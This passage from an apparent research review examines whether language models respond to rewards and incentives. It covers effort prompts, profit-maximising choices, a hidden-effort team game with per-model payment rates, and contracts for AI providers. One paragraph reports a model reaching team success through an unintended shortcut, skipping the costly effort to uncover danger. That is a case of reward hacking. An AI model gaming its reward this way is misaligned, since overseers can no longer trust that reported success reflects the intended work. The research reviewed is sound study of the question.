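The models could clearly vary the quality of their writing, since an instruction to try hard improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Offering a reward that they supposedly wanted improved it in none. Larger gaps in the ranking didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of the time, because of the cost.

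*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports behaviour that looks more like that of humans. Models that reported more motivation for a task performed better and put in more effort, and prompts designed to motivate them raised the motivation they reported. But this correlation doesn't show that a reward caused better work, because a model might report more motivation for the tasks it is good at.

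### Models that are told to maximise a payoff

The results are quite different when the prompt gives a model a payoff to maximise and a choice that affects it. Sreenivas and Larson told three language models to maximise net profit, gave them a record of their last 20 decisions, and asked them to choose between a cheap and an expensive model. All three responded to their share of the reward, though two of them, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, chose the expensive model too often at low shares. This tests whether a model can work out a profitable choice, but it is little evidence of whether the model would pursue profit without being told to.

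Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a team game with hidden effort. A model can keep a local reward of 0.35, or give it up and incur a cost k to uncover a danger that threatens its partner, in which case the team succeeds. In the main test, the model's gain from team success equals its share a, so uncovering the danger is profitable for the model only if a is above 0.35 + k. Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model, with a scripted partner.

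Three models switched close to the predicted share. This is how often they paid when the share was 0.05 below the break-even point, exactly at it and 0.05 above:

| Model | Below | At | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, paid in 97.9% of the cases in which paying would cost it more than it gained, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Paying is most attractive when the partner does its part, as the scripted partner always did, so keeping the local reward was the dominant strategy in those cases. Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3% of them, but only 15% of the time just below the break-even point, so it must have paid more often when the private loss was larger. In the reasons they gave, the two models sometimes acknowledged the loss and put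 the partner's safety first.

Fable 5 behaved differently when the whole game ran without scripted partners. It paid 56% of the time when uncovering the danger was free, 6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. I would not read a stable preference, such as generosity, into either result. There were only 45 episodes at each cost, and the model looked almost indifferent to incentives in one version of the game and very sensitive to them in the other.

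Malenfant also found that a model reached the rewarded outcome without the intended effort. An automatic method rewrote the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model paid to uncover the danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the dangerous option always had the highest visible value, so the model could avoid it without looking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Carroll's principal worries about this kind of unknown shortcut, and a contract that paid for team success would have rewarded it in full.

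### The firm behind the model

The firm that supplies a language model, not the model itself, keeps the money customers pay. The firm also decides which model answers, how long it may reason and what its default settings are. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, acknowledge that treating AI agents as maximisers of money partly conflates them with their providers, but argue that the assumption is still useful because agents may absorb a provider's goals through training or design.

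Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's main example concerns the provider. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse at complex work. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to changes that let the model set its own thinking time and made medium the default effort setting. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that both changes save the provider money. The changes also make answers faster, which many customers want. The episode therefore shows that a provider can lower effort for all its customers at once, but not that it did so to cut costs.

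Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also describe a contract that could make a provider use its best model. The customer checks the length of an answer for free and pays for a closer check only if the answer is short. She pays $0.47 for a short answer that passes and $0.03 for a long one. On benchmark data for three older OpenAI models, this leaves her 14% better off than the best simpler contract. That figure was calculated by assuming the provider picks whichever model earns it the most, and the contract was not tried on a provider.

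Some sellers are already moving toward payment by results. Amazon's 2026 guidance on AI agents, for instance, recommends a set amount for each job candidate screened and another for each successful hire. A proper test would randomly assign customers to pay by the token or by results, and compare which models the provider ran for them and how good the work was. All the experiments described here instead change what a model is told about its reward, without changing what the provider earns.
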